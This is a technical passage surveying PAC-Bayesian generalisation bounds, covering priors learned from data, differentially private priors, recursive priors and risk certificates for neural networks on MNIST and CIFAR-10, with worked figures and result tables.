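| 1 | 10⁻³ | 8.3 | 0.013 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | 29.0 | 0.033 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰³ | 238.6 | 0.216 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰³ | 2,310.9 | 0.901 |

Rescaling the measurement would fix any one row, but only if the user knew the right scale in advance. The exchangeable prior is uniform over the midpoints of the cells that the training and ghost patterns form together. Its divergence is at most h log[(k + 1)N + 1] + 2^h log 2 for every rule, and Catoni notes that the fixed prior has no such uniform bound. In all four rows, the divergence is at most 9.0 for k = 1 and 11.1 for k = 15, and the guarantees for the ghost sample are 0.027 and 0.017 respectively. The fixed prior is slightly better in the first row, where its scale happens to be right.

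The appendix also shows how to compute the Gibbs posterior's normalising constant exactly. For a given cell, the errors under different combinations of answers depend on different entries of the table, so the average over all tables splits into a product:

π[exp(−λr)] = Σ over cells t of L_t · Π over combinations c of { average over labels y of exp(−λe_t(c, y)) },

where e_t(c, y) is the fraction of the sample with answers c and a label other than y. The work is proportional to at most (N + 1)^h · 2^h times the number of labels. For 1,000 examples and two labels, this is about 4,000 operations with one measurement and 3 × 10¹³ with four, so larger problems again need Monte Carlo approximation.

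A user who observes the ghost patterns can also localise the exchangeable prior. For thresholds, the excess risk typically grows in proportion to the number of points between a cut-off and the best one. The mean excess risk at inverse temperature ξ is therefore about 1/ξ, and the empirical dimension is about 1. Localisation removes the remaining logarithm of N, but for a model this simple it slightly worsens the bound at 1,000 examples.

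## Priors learned from data for classifiers and neural networks

Many users want a guarantee for a classifier they have already trained, often a neural network with more weights than training examples. A fixed prior is then far from the trained predictor, and the divergence between them dominates the bound. Researchers have tried to bring the prior closer, either by using Catoni's unknown localised prior and bounding its divergence from the posterior, or by training a prior on part of the sample.

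### A divergence bound that depends only on the temperature

Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor (2010), in *Distribution-Dependent PAC-Bayes Priors*, took up Catoni's idea, and their longer article of 2013 contains the bound that later work uses. They give the posterior and the prior the same inverse temperature λ, so that ρ = π_exp(−λr) and π̄ = π_exp(−λR). Their starting point is an inequality that Langford and Seeger proved in 2001 and Andreas Maurer sharpened in 2004. For any prior π that does not depend on the sample, with probability at least 1 − ε, every posterior ρ satisfies

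kl(ρ(r) ‖ ρ(R)) ≤ [K(ρ, π) + ℓ]/N, with ℓ = log(2√N/ε),

where kl(p ‖ q) stands for the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, which works out as (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] + p log(p/q). Pinsker's inequality, kl(p ‖ q) ≥ 2(q − p)², turns this into a limit on the gap between the two risks.

The proof has three steps.

1. Expanding the divergence as in Catoni's proof gives K(ρ, π̄) ≤ λ[ρ(R) − ρ(r)] + λ[π̄(r) − π̄(R)].
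2. The inequality above, with π̄ as the prior, limits both gaps at once. For π̄ itself the divergence is zero. Writing K for K(ρ, π̄), we get K ≤ λ√((K + ℓ)/(2N)) + λ√(ℓ/(2N)).
3. Solving for K gives K(ρ, π̄) ≤ λ²/(2N) + λ√(2ℓ/N).

Putting this back into the inequality and using Pinsker once more yields

ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + λ/(2N) + √(ℓ/(2N)).

Later restatements have slightly larger constants. The right side contains neither a divergence nor a dimension. The next table gives the upper bound on K(ρ, π̄) at ε = 0.01 for three ways of choosing λ.

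| Sample size N | λ = 100 | λ = √(20N) | λ = 0.693N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.2 | 28.7 | 332 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 29.9 | 2,710 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 | 31.0 | 25,043 |

At a fixed temperature, the divergence tends to zero as the sample grows, because r approaches R and the two Gibbs distributions converge. If λ grows in proportion to N, the upper bound on the divergence grows too, and the margin λ/(2N) stays at 0.35 for every N. Catoni's localised complexity term for sub-model B is 19.8 in all three rows of the last column.

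Sub-model B shows that a prior learned from data can give a weaker guarantee in a small sample. If B's mean empirical risk is 0.20 + 10/λ and N = 1,000, the lowest guarantee with the learned prior is 0.401, near λ = 145. The fixed prior gives 0.355 and Catoni's localised bound gives 0.328. B has an empirical dimension of only 10, but the differences would be the same if B were a network with a million weights.

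### Oneto and colleagues' refinement

Oneto, Ridella and Anguita, in *Tuning the Distribution Dependent Prior in the PAC-Bayes Framework*, sharpen the argument in two places. Since π̄ does not depend on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality is enough to control its gap, which removes a logarithm of N from that term. They also leave the posterior's own gap in the bound instead of replacing it with a limit. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

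kl(ρ(r) ‖ ρ(R)) ≤ [λ|ρ(R) − ρ(r)| + λ√(log(1/δ)/(2N)) + log(2√N/δ)]/N,

and the user solves for ρ(R), which appears on both sides. At N = 1,000, λ = 693 and 99 per cent confidence, Pinsker's inequality gives a margin of 0.40, compared with 0.54 for the version of the earlier bound that they set out to improve. The exact solution above already gives 0.41, so most of that gain comes from the algebra. The refinement helps more when the posterior makes almost no errors on the sample. With ρ(r) = 0 and λ = 100, the guarantee is 0.016 instead of 0.027.

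Oneto and colleagues also let the user choose λ after seeing the sample, by dividing the failure probability over a logarithmic grid. At N = 1,000 the grid has up to 63 values, which add at most 4.1 to the confidence term. Their experiment is a toy problem with at most 200 examples, in which linear rules separate points on two circles. The circles overlap in one of the two settings. Tuning λ loosens the bound slightly in this experiment, and a badly chosen λ loosens it much more. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022), a survey, gives a still tighter limit on the same divergence and extends the bound of Lever and colleagues to data gathered by a learner whose earlier choices affect what it sees.

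### Random labels and the private prior

Depending on λ alone is a more serious problem for neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, point out that the bound holds for every data distribution, including one with purely random labels. It must therefore be loose at any λ at which the posterior could overfit random labels, even if the actual data are easy to learn.

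They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by training a fully connected network with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step so that the weights settle approximately into a Gibbs distribution. With random labels, the network learned nothing at λ below about 1,000 and overfitted heavily once λ exceeded the number of training examples. The bound rose sharply there, correctly reflecting the overfitting. With the true labels, the training error went to zero and the gap between training and test error eventually shrank as λ grew, but the bound again rose sharply and became useless.

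Their alternative is a prior that depends on the sample only weakly. An algorithm is differentially private with parameter a if changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^a. If such an algorithm chooses the prior, the inequality of Langford and Seeger still holds, with ℓ increased by log 2 and with the extra term

a²/2 + a√(log(4/ε)/(2N))

on the right. A single draw from a Gibbs posterior at λ₁ is private with a = 2λ₁Δ/N, where Δ is the range of the loss. Dziugaite and Roy therefore train at a high temperature, centre a Gaussian prior on the resulting weights, and continue at a lower temperature to obtain the posterior. On MNIST with λ₁ = 1,000, the privacy terms add only about one percentage point.

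| Inverse temperature of the posterior | 3,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Bound with the private prior | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Bound of Lever and colleagues | 0.26 | 1 | 1 |

The private prior keeps the actual divergence in the bound, so the bound can be tighter when the data are easy. But the guarantee worsens while the test error improves, partly because the divergence is hard to estimate at low temperatures. The privacy argument also assumes that the Langevin algorithm has come close to its limiting distribution. Dziugaite and Roy could not check this, but they never saw a test error above a bound.

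### Training the prior on part of the sample

A simpler method is to train the prior on m examples and evaluate the bound on the other N − m. The prior is fixed given the first m examples, so any PAC-Bayesian bound applies to the rest. The posterior may use all N examples. The trained prior concentrates on predictors that did well on the m examples, much as π_exp(−βR) concentrates on those with low risk, but unlike π_exp(−βR), it can be computed.

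In 2007, Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed learning the prior from part of the data. *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors* (Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues, 2012) developed the idea for support vector machines, which are linear rules that separate two classes with a wide margin. For such rules the usual posterior is a Gaussian with unit variance in every direction, centred at μw, where w is the trained direction and μ sets how closely the random rules follow it. A prior centred at zero has a divergence of μ²/2, or 200 at μ = 20. If half of a sample of 1,000 gives a direction ten degrees away from w, a prior centred at distance 20 along that direction has a divergence of 6.1. Only 500 examples remain for the bound, but the divergence per example still drops from 0.2 to 0.012.

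The same paper has a second construction, which sets no data aside and centres the prior on the unknown mean of the label times the pattern's features. The sample average is close to this mean, so the bound uses the distance from the average plus an allowance for the estimation error. Like Catoni's prior, this one depends on the distribution and not on the sample. Parrado-Hernández and colleagues also turned both priors into learning algorithms, which penalise the distance from the prior's centre instead of the length of the weight vector.

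One might expect splitting to be a makeshift, inferior to a localised prior if only the distribution were known. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, found that conditioning on data can be essential for a tight bound even when the user knows the distribution exactly. The chain rule for mutual information explains why. Let S₁ be the first m examples and S₂ the rest. Then

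I(sample; predictor) = I(S₁; predictor) + I(S₂; predictor, given S₁).

The left side is the average divergence from the best distribution-dependent prior, and it is divided by N in the bound. If the prior may also depend on S₁, the average divergence from the best such prior is only the last term, but it is divided by N − m. Splitting therefore gives a lower complexity per example if the first m examples contribute more than a fraction m/N of the information.

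Training a network could well behave like the following example. Suppose that the first 100 of 1,000 examples determine which of 10²⁰ equally likely regions the weights end up in, and the other 900 determine which of ten predictors in that region is selected. The posterior's divergence from the best distribution-dependent prior is then 48.4, or 0.048 per example. Conditioning the prior on the first 100 examples reduces the divergence to 2.3, or 0.0026 per remaining example.

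When the prior is learned from data, however, the held-out examples can end up serving only as a test set. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained priors for networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, observe that the resulting posteriors hardly moved from their priors and performed no better. If the divergence between posterior and prior is zero, the bound only measures the prior's error on the held-out examples. For 25,000 held-out examples, an error of 0.20 and 99 per cent confidence, its margin above that error is about 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for a classical test-set bound on a single fixed predictor. The PAC-Bayesian part helps only if the posterior improves on the prior.

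### Recursive priors

Splitting also wastes data. The margin depends only on the N − m examples outside the prior's training set, so a user who updates the prior ten times ends up with a margin set by the last batch. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, avoid this by splitting the risk instead. If ρ₁ is the posterior from the first round and ρ₂ the one from the next, then for any g between 0 and 1,

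ρ₂(R) = [ρ₂(R) − gρ₁(R)] + gρ₁(R).

All N examples can be used to bound the last term, because the prior of ρ₁ is fixed. The bracket is an excess loss, bounded with ρ₁ as the prior and estimated on the examples outside the first batch. With more rounds, the same split applies to ρ₁ and so on back to the start. If g = 1/2, a poor guarantee of 0.40 for the first posterior contributes only 0.025 after four further rounds.

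*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that this works only if the bound on the excess loss takes advantage of its small variance. For g = 1/2, the excess loss on one example is −1/2, 0, 1/2 or 1, and for two accurate predictors it is almost always 0. Rescaling these values to the range from 0 to 1 moves 0 to 1/3, and the kl inequality then allows for the variance of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3, which is much larger than the actual variance. Wu and colleagues instead write the excess loss as −1/2 plus half the sum of three zero-or-one variables, which record whether it reaches 0, 1/2 and 1. The first is almost always 1 and the other two are almost always 0, so the kl inequality is tight for each.

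### Certificates for networks with an untrained prior

A certificate based on an untrained prior is harder to obtain, but it tests whether the theory can account for everything the network learned in training. The standard method uses a Gaussian prior centred at the network's random initial weights and a Gaussian posterior with its own mean and variance for each weight. Gradient descent then minimises the bound. In 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained a certificate of 0.3155 on MNIST with all ten classes, for a fully connected network whose test error was 0.092. Another of their objectives, which gave less weight to the divergence, reduced the test error to 0.029 but raised the certificate to 0.552.

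García-Pérez and colleagues improved the training objective. The tightest risk guarantee from the kl inequality has no closed formula, so earlier work minimised a looser one. They proved that

ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r) + κ + √(2ρ(r)κ), with κ = [K(ρ, π) + ℓ]/N,

which is always tighter than the formula that served as their baseline. They also calculated the gradient of the exact bound by implicit differentiation. To aim at the error count, they rescaled the gradient of the cross-entropy, the networks' surrogate loss, by the observed ratio of the two losses.

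The MNIST experiments used fully connected networks with 600 units in each hidden layer. At 97.5 per cent confidence, the new formula gave a certificate of 0.335 for a randomised network with a test error of 0.163, while the baseline objective gave 0.425. Targeting the error count lowered the best certificate to 0.325, and tuning the weight of the divergence brought all three objectives to 0.315, almost exactly the 2021 figure. The looser objective therefore does just as well with the right weight, and the improved formulas mainly save the user from searching for that weight.

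The new method made the most difference on CIFAR-10. A four-layer convolutional network with 9,946 weights received an error certificate of 0.738, compared with an error of 0.9 for random guessing. García-Pérez and colleagues describe this as the first non-trivial PAC-Bayesian guarantee for a neural network on the full data set without a trained prior. A network with 315,722 weights received a certificate of 0.758. For deeper networks, the best strategy was to leave the posterior at the prior, which makes the bound useless. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute this to a divergence that grows with the number of weights, although far fewer directions matter. They doubt that the current framework can explain why deep learning works.

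### Reading the complexity off the training curve

*Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil, 2026; first released in October 2025) studies networks large enough to fit random labels. The posterior is the Gibbs distribution at inverse temperature λ. Its divergence from the prior is the area A between the curve of mean training loss against inverse temperature, from 0 to λ, and the horizontal line at the curve's final value. If a predictor drawn from the posterior has zero training loss, its risk is at most 2(A + ℓ)/N.

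They write that work on generalisation seems to have overlooked this identity, though Catoni's monograph uses it throughout. The application is new. At low temperatures an oversized network reaches almost zero training error on both true and random labels, so the final error is nearly the same for both. At high temperatures the error falls quickly for true labels and slowly for random ones, so the area is much larger for random labels.

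Most of the experiments use 8,000 examples and two classes (digits 0–4 against 5–9 on MNIST, animals against vehicles on CIFAR-10).

1. Train the network with Langevin dynamics at λ = 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and so on, doubling up to 64,000, and record a running mean of the loss at each value.
2. Multiply the width of each step by the loss at its hotter end and add up the products to get an overestimate of the integral. Subtracting λ times the final loss gives the area A.
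3. Do the same with randomly assigned labels, for which the true error is exactly 1/2.
4. Find the smallest factor that, multiplied by the random-label area, keeps the bound for random labels at 1/2 or above at every temperature.
5. Multiply the true-label area by this factor and put the result into the kl inequality.

Steps 3 to 5 are a calibration, which is needed because Langevin dynamics only approximates the Gibbs posterior. Known convergence results would require step sizes of about 10⁻⁷ even under generous assumptions, but the experiments used 0.005 to 0.01. Maurer and colleagues assume that the approximation distorts the areas for true and random labels in the same proportion. They sketch a justification for Bayesian linear regression at low temperatures. They argue that similar reasoning covers generalised linear models and networks so wide that they are almost linear in their weights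 (the neural tangent kernel regime), if a known bound on the approximation error is sharp.

| Data and network | Calibration factor | Test error at λ = 64,000 | Bound at λ = 64,000 | Bound at λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.77 | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0.177 |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 0.26 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 0.08 | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.089 |
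| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 0.89 | 0.172 | 0.227 | 0.291 |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 0.24 | 0.178 | 0.281 | 0.364 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 (convolutional) | 0.18 | 0.090 | 0.203 | 0.233 |

With true labels, the bound is above the test error in every row and often close to it. With random labels, the two-hidden-layer networks have a training error of about 0.1 or less at λ = 64,000, and the bound stays above 0.5. The calibration guarantees a bound above 0.5 in this case, so only the results with true labels test the method.

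These figures are estimates, not guaranteed bounds. Every calibration factor is below 1, so the calibration always lowers the bound, and for LeNet-5 it reduces the area to a twelfth. For random labels, the PAC-Bayesian theorem implies that the true divergence is at least the value that brings the bound to 1/2. At the temperature that determines the factor, the calibrated area equals this minimum, so it may be too small. It is large enough only if the theorem is nearly tight, which Maurer and colleagues assume.

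They also cover training that stops early. If a Markov process starts from the prior and has the Gibbs distribution as its limit, its divergence from the prior is at most a weighted average of the full integral and λ times the prior's mean loss. The weight on the prior's loss falls from 1 towards 0 as training proceeds. With λ = 64,000, a sample size of N = 8,000 and a mean loss of one half, the bound at the start is 32,000, which is four times N and too large to be useful. The training curve affects the bound only as the process converges.

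For the full ten-class MNIST task they compare their results with the networks of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, again with an untrained prior.

| Network and method | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 0.092 | 0.316 |
| Fully connected, Maurer and colleagues | 0.034 | 0.247 |
| Convolutional, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 0.051 | 0.217 |
| Convolutional, Maurer and colleagues | 0.018 | 0.203 |

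The Langevin networks are more accurate and have tighter risk bounds, without a special training objective. But their bounds depend on the quality of the Langevin approximation, so the two guarantees being compared are not equally strong.

### Localisation and the choice of architecture

None of these network experiments evaluates Catoni's computable localised bound. Lever and colleagues' bound has a localised prior but uses nothing about the data except λ. García-Pérez and colleagues' certificates and Maurer and colleagues' area both use a fixed prior, so the path starts at λ = 0.

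A rough calculation suggests that starting the integral later could help. For the MNIST network with two hidden layers, the training error is 0.5 at λ = 0, 0.17 at 500 and 0.10 at 1,000. If the loss in the integral were the error count, the steps up to 1,000 would add 500 × 0.5 + 500 × 0.17 = 335 to the sum, or 0.042 per example before calibration. A localised prior at β = 1,000 would remove most of this, but would add a second confidence term and increase the multiplier. The Langevin runs already provide the losses needed for the calculation.

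None of the experiments weights several architectures by a posterior. Maurer and colleagues compute a separate bound for each network and suggest choosing the network with the lowest bound. In their two-class experiments, the bounds rank the networks in the same order as the test error does, even when computed at λ = 1,000. García-Pérez and colleagues also report a separate certificate for each CIFAR-10 network.

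These experiments compare at most three architectures per data set, so a posterior over architectures would change little. Selecting one of three equally weighted networks adds at most 2 log 3 = 2.2 to Catoni's partially localised bound, while the divergence within a single network is about 2,500 for the best CIFAR-10 certificate and about 6,400 for the 0.315 certificate on MNIST. Scores that differ by hundreds would also put almost all the posterior weight on one network. Weighting could matter for a very long list of similar architectures, such as the candidates in an automated search.
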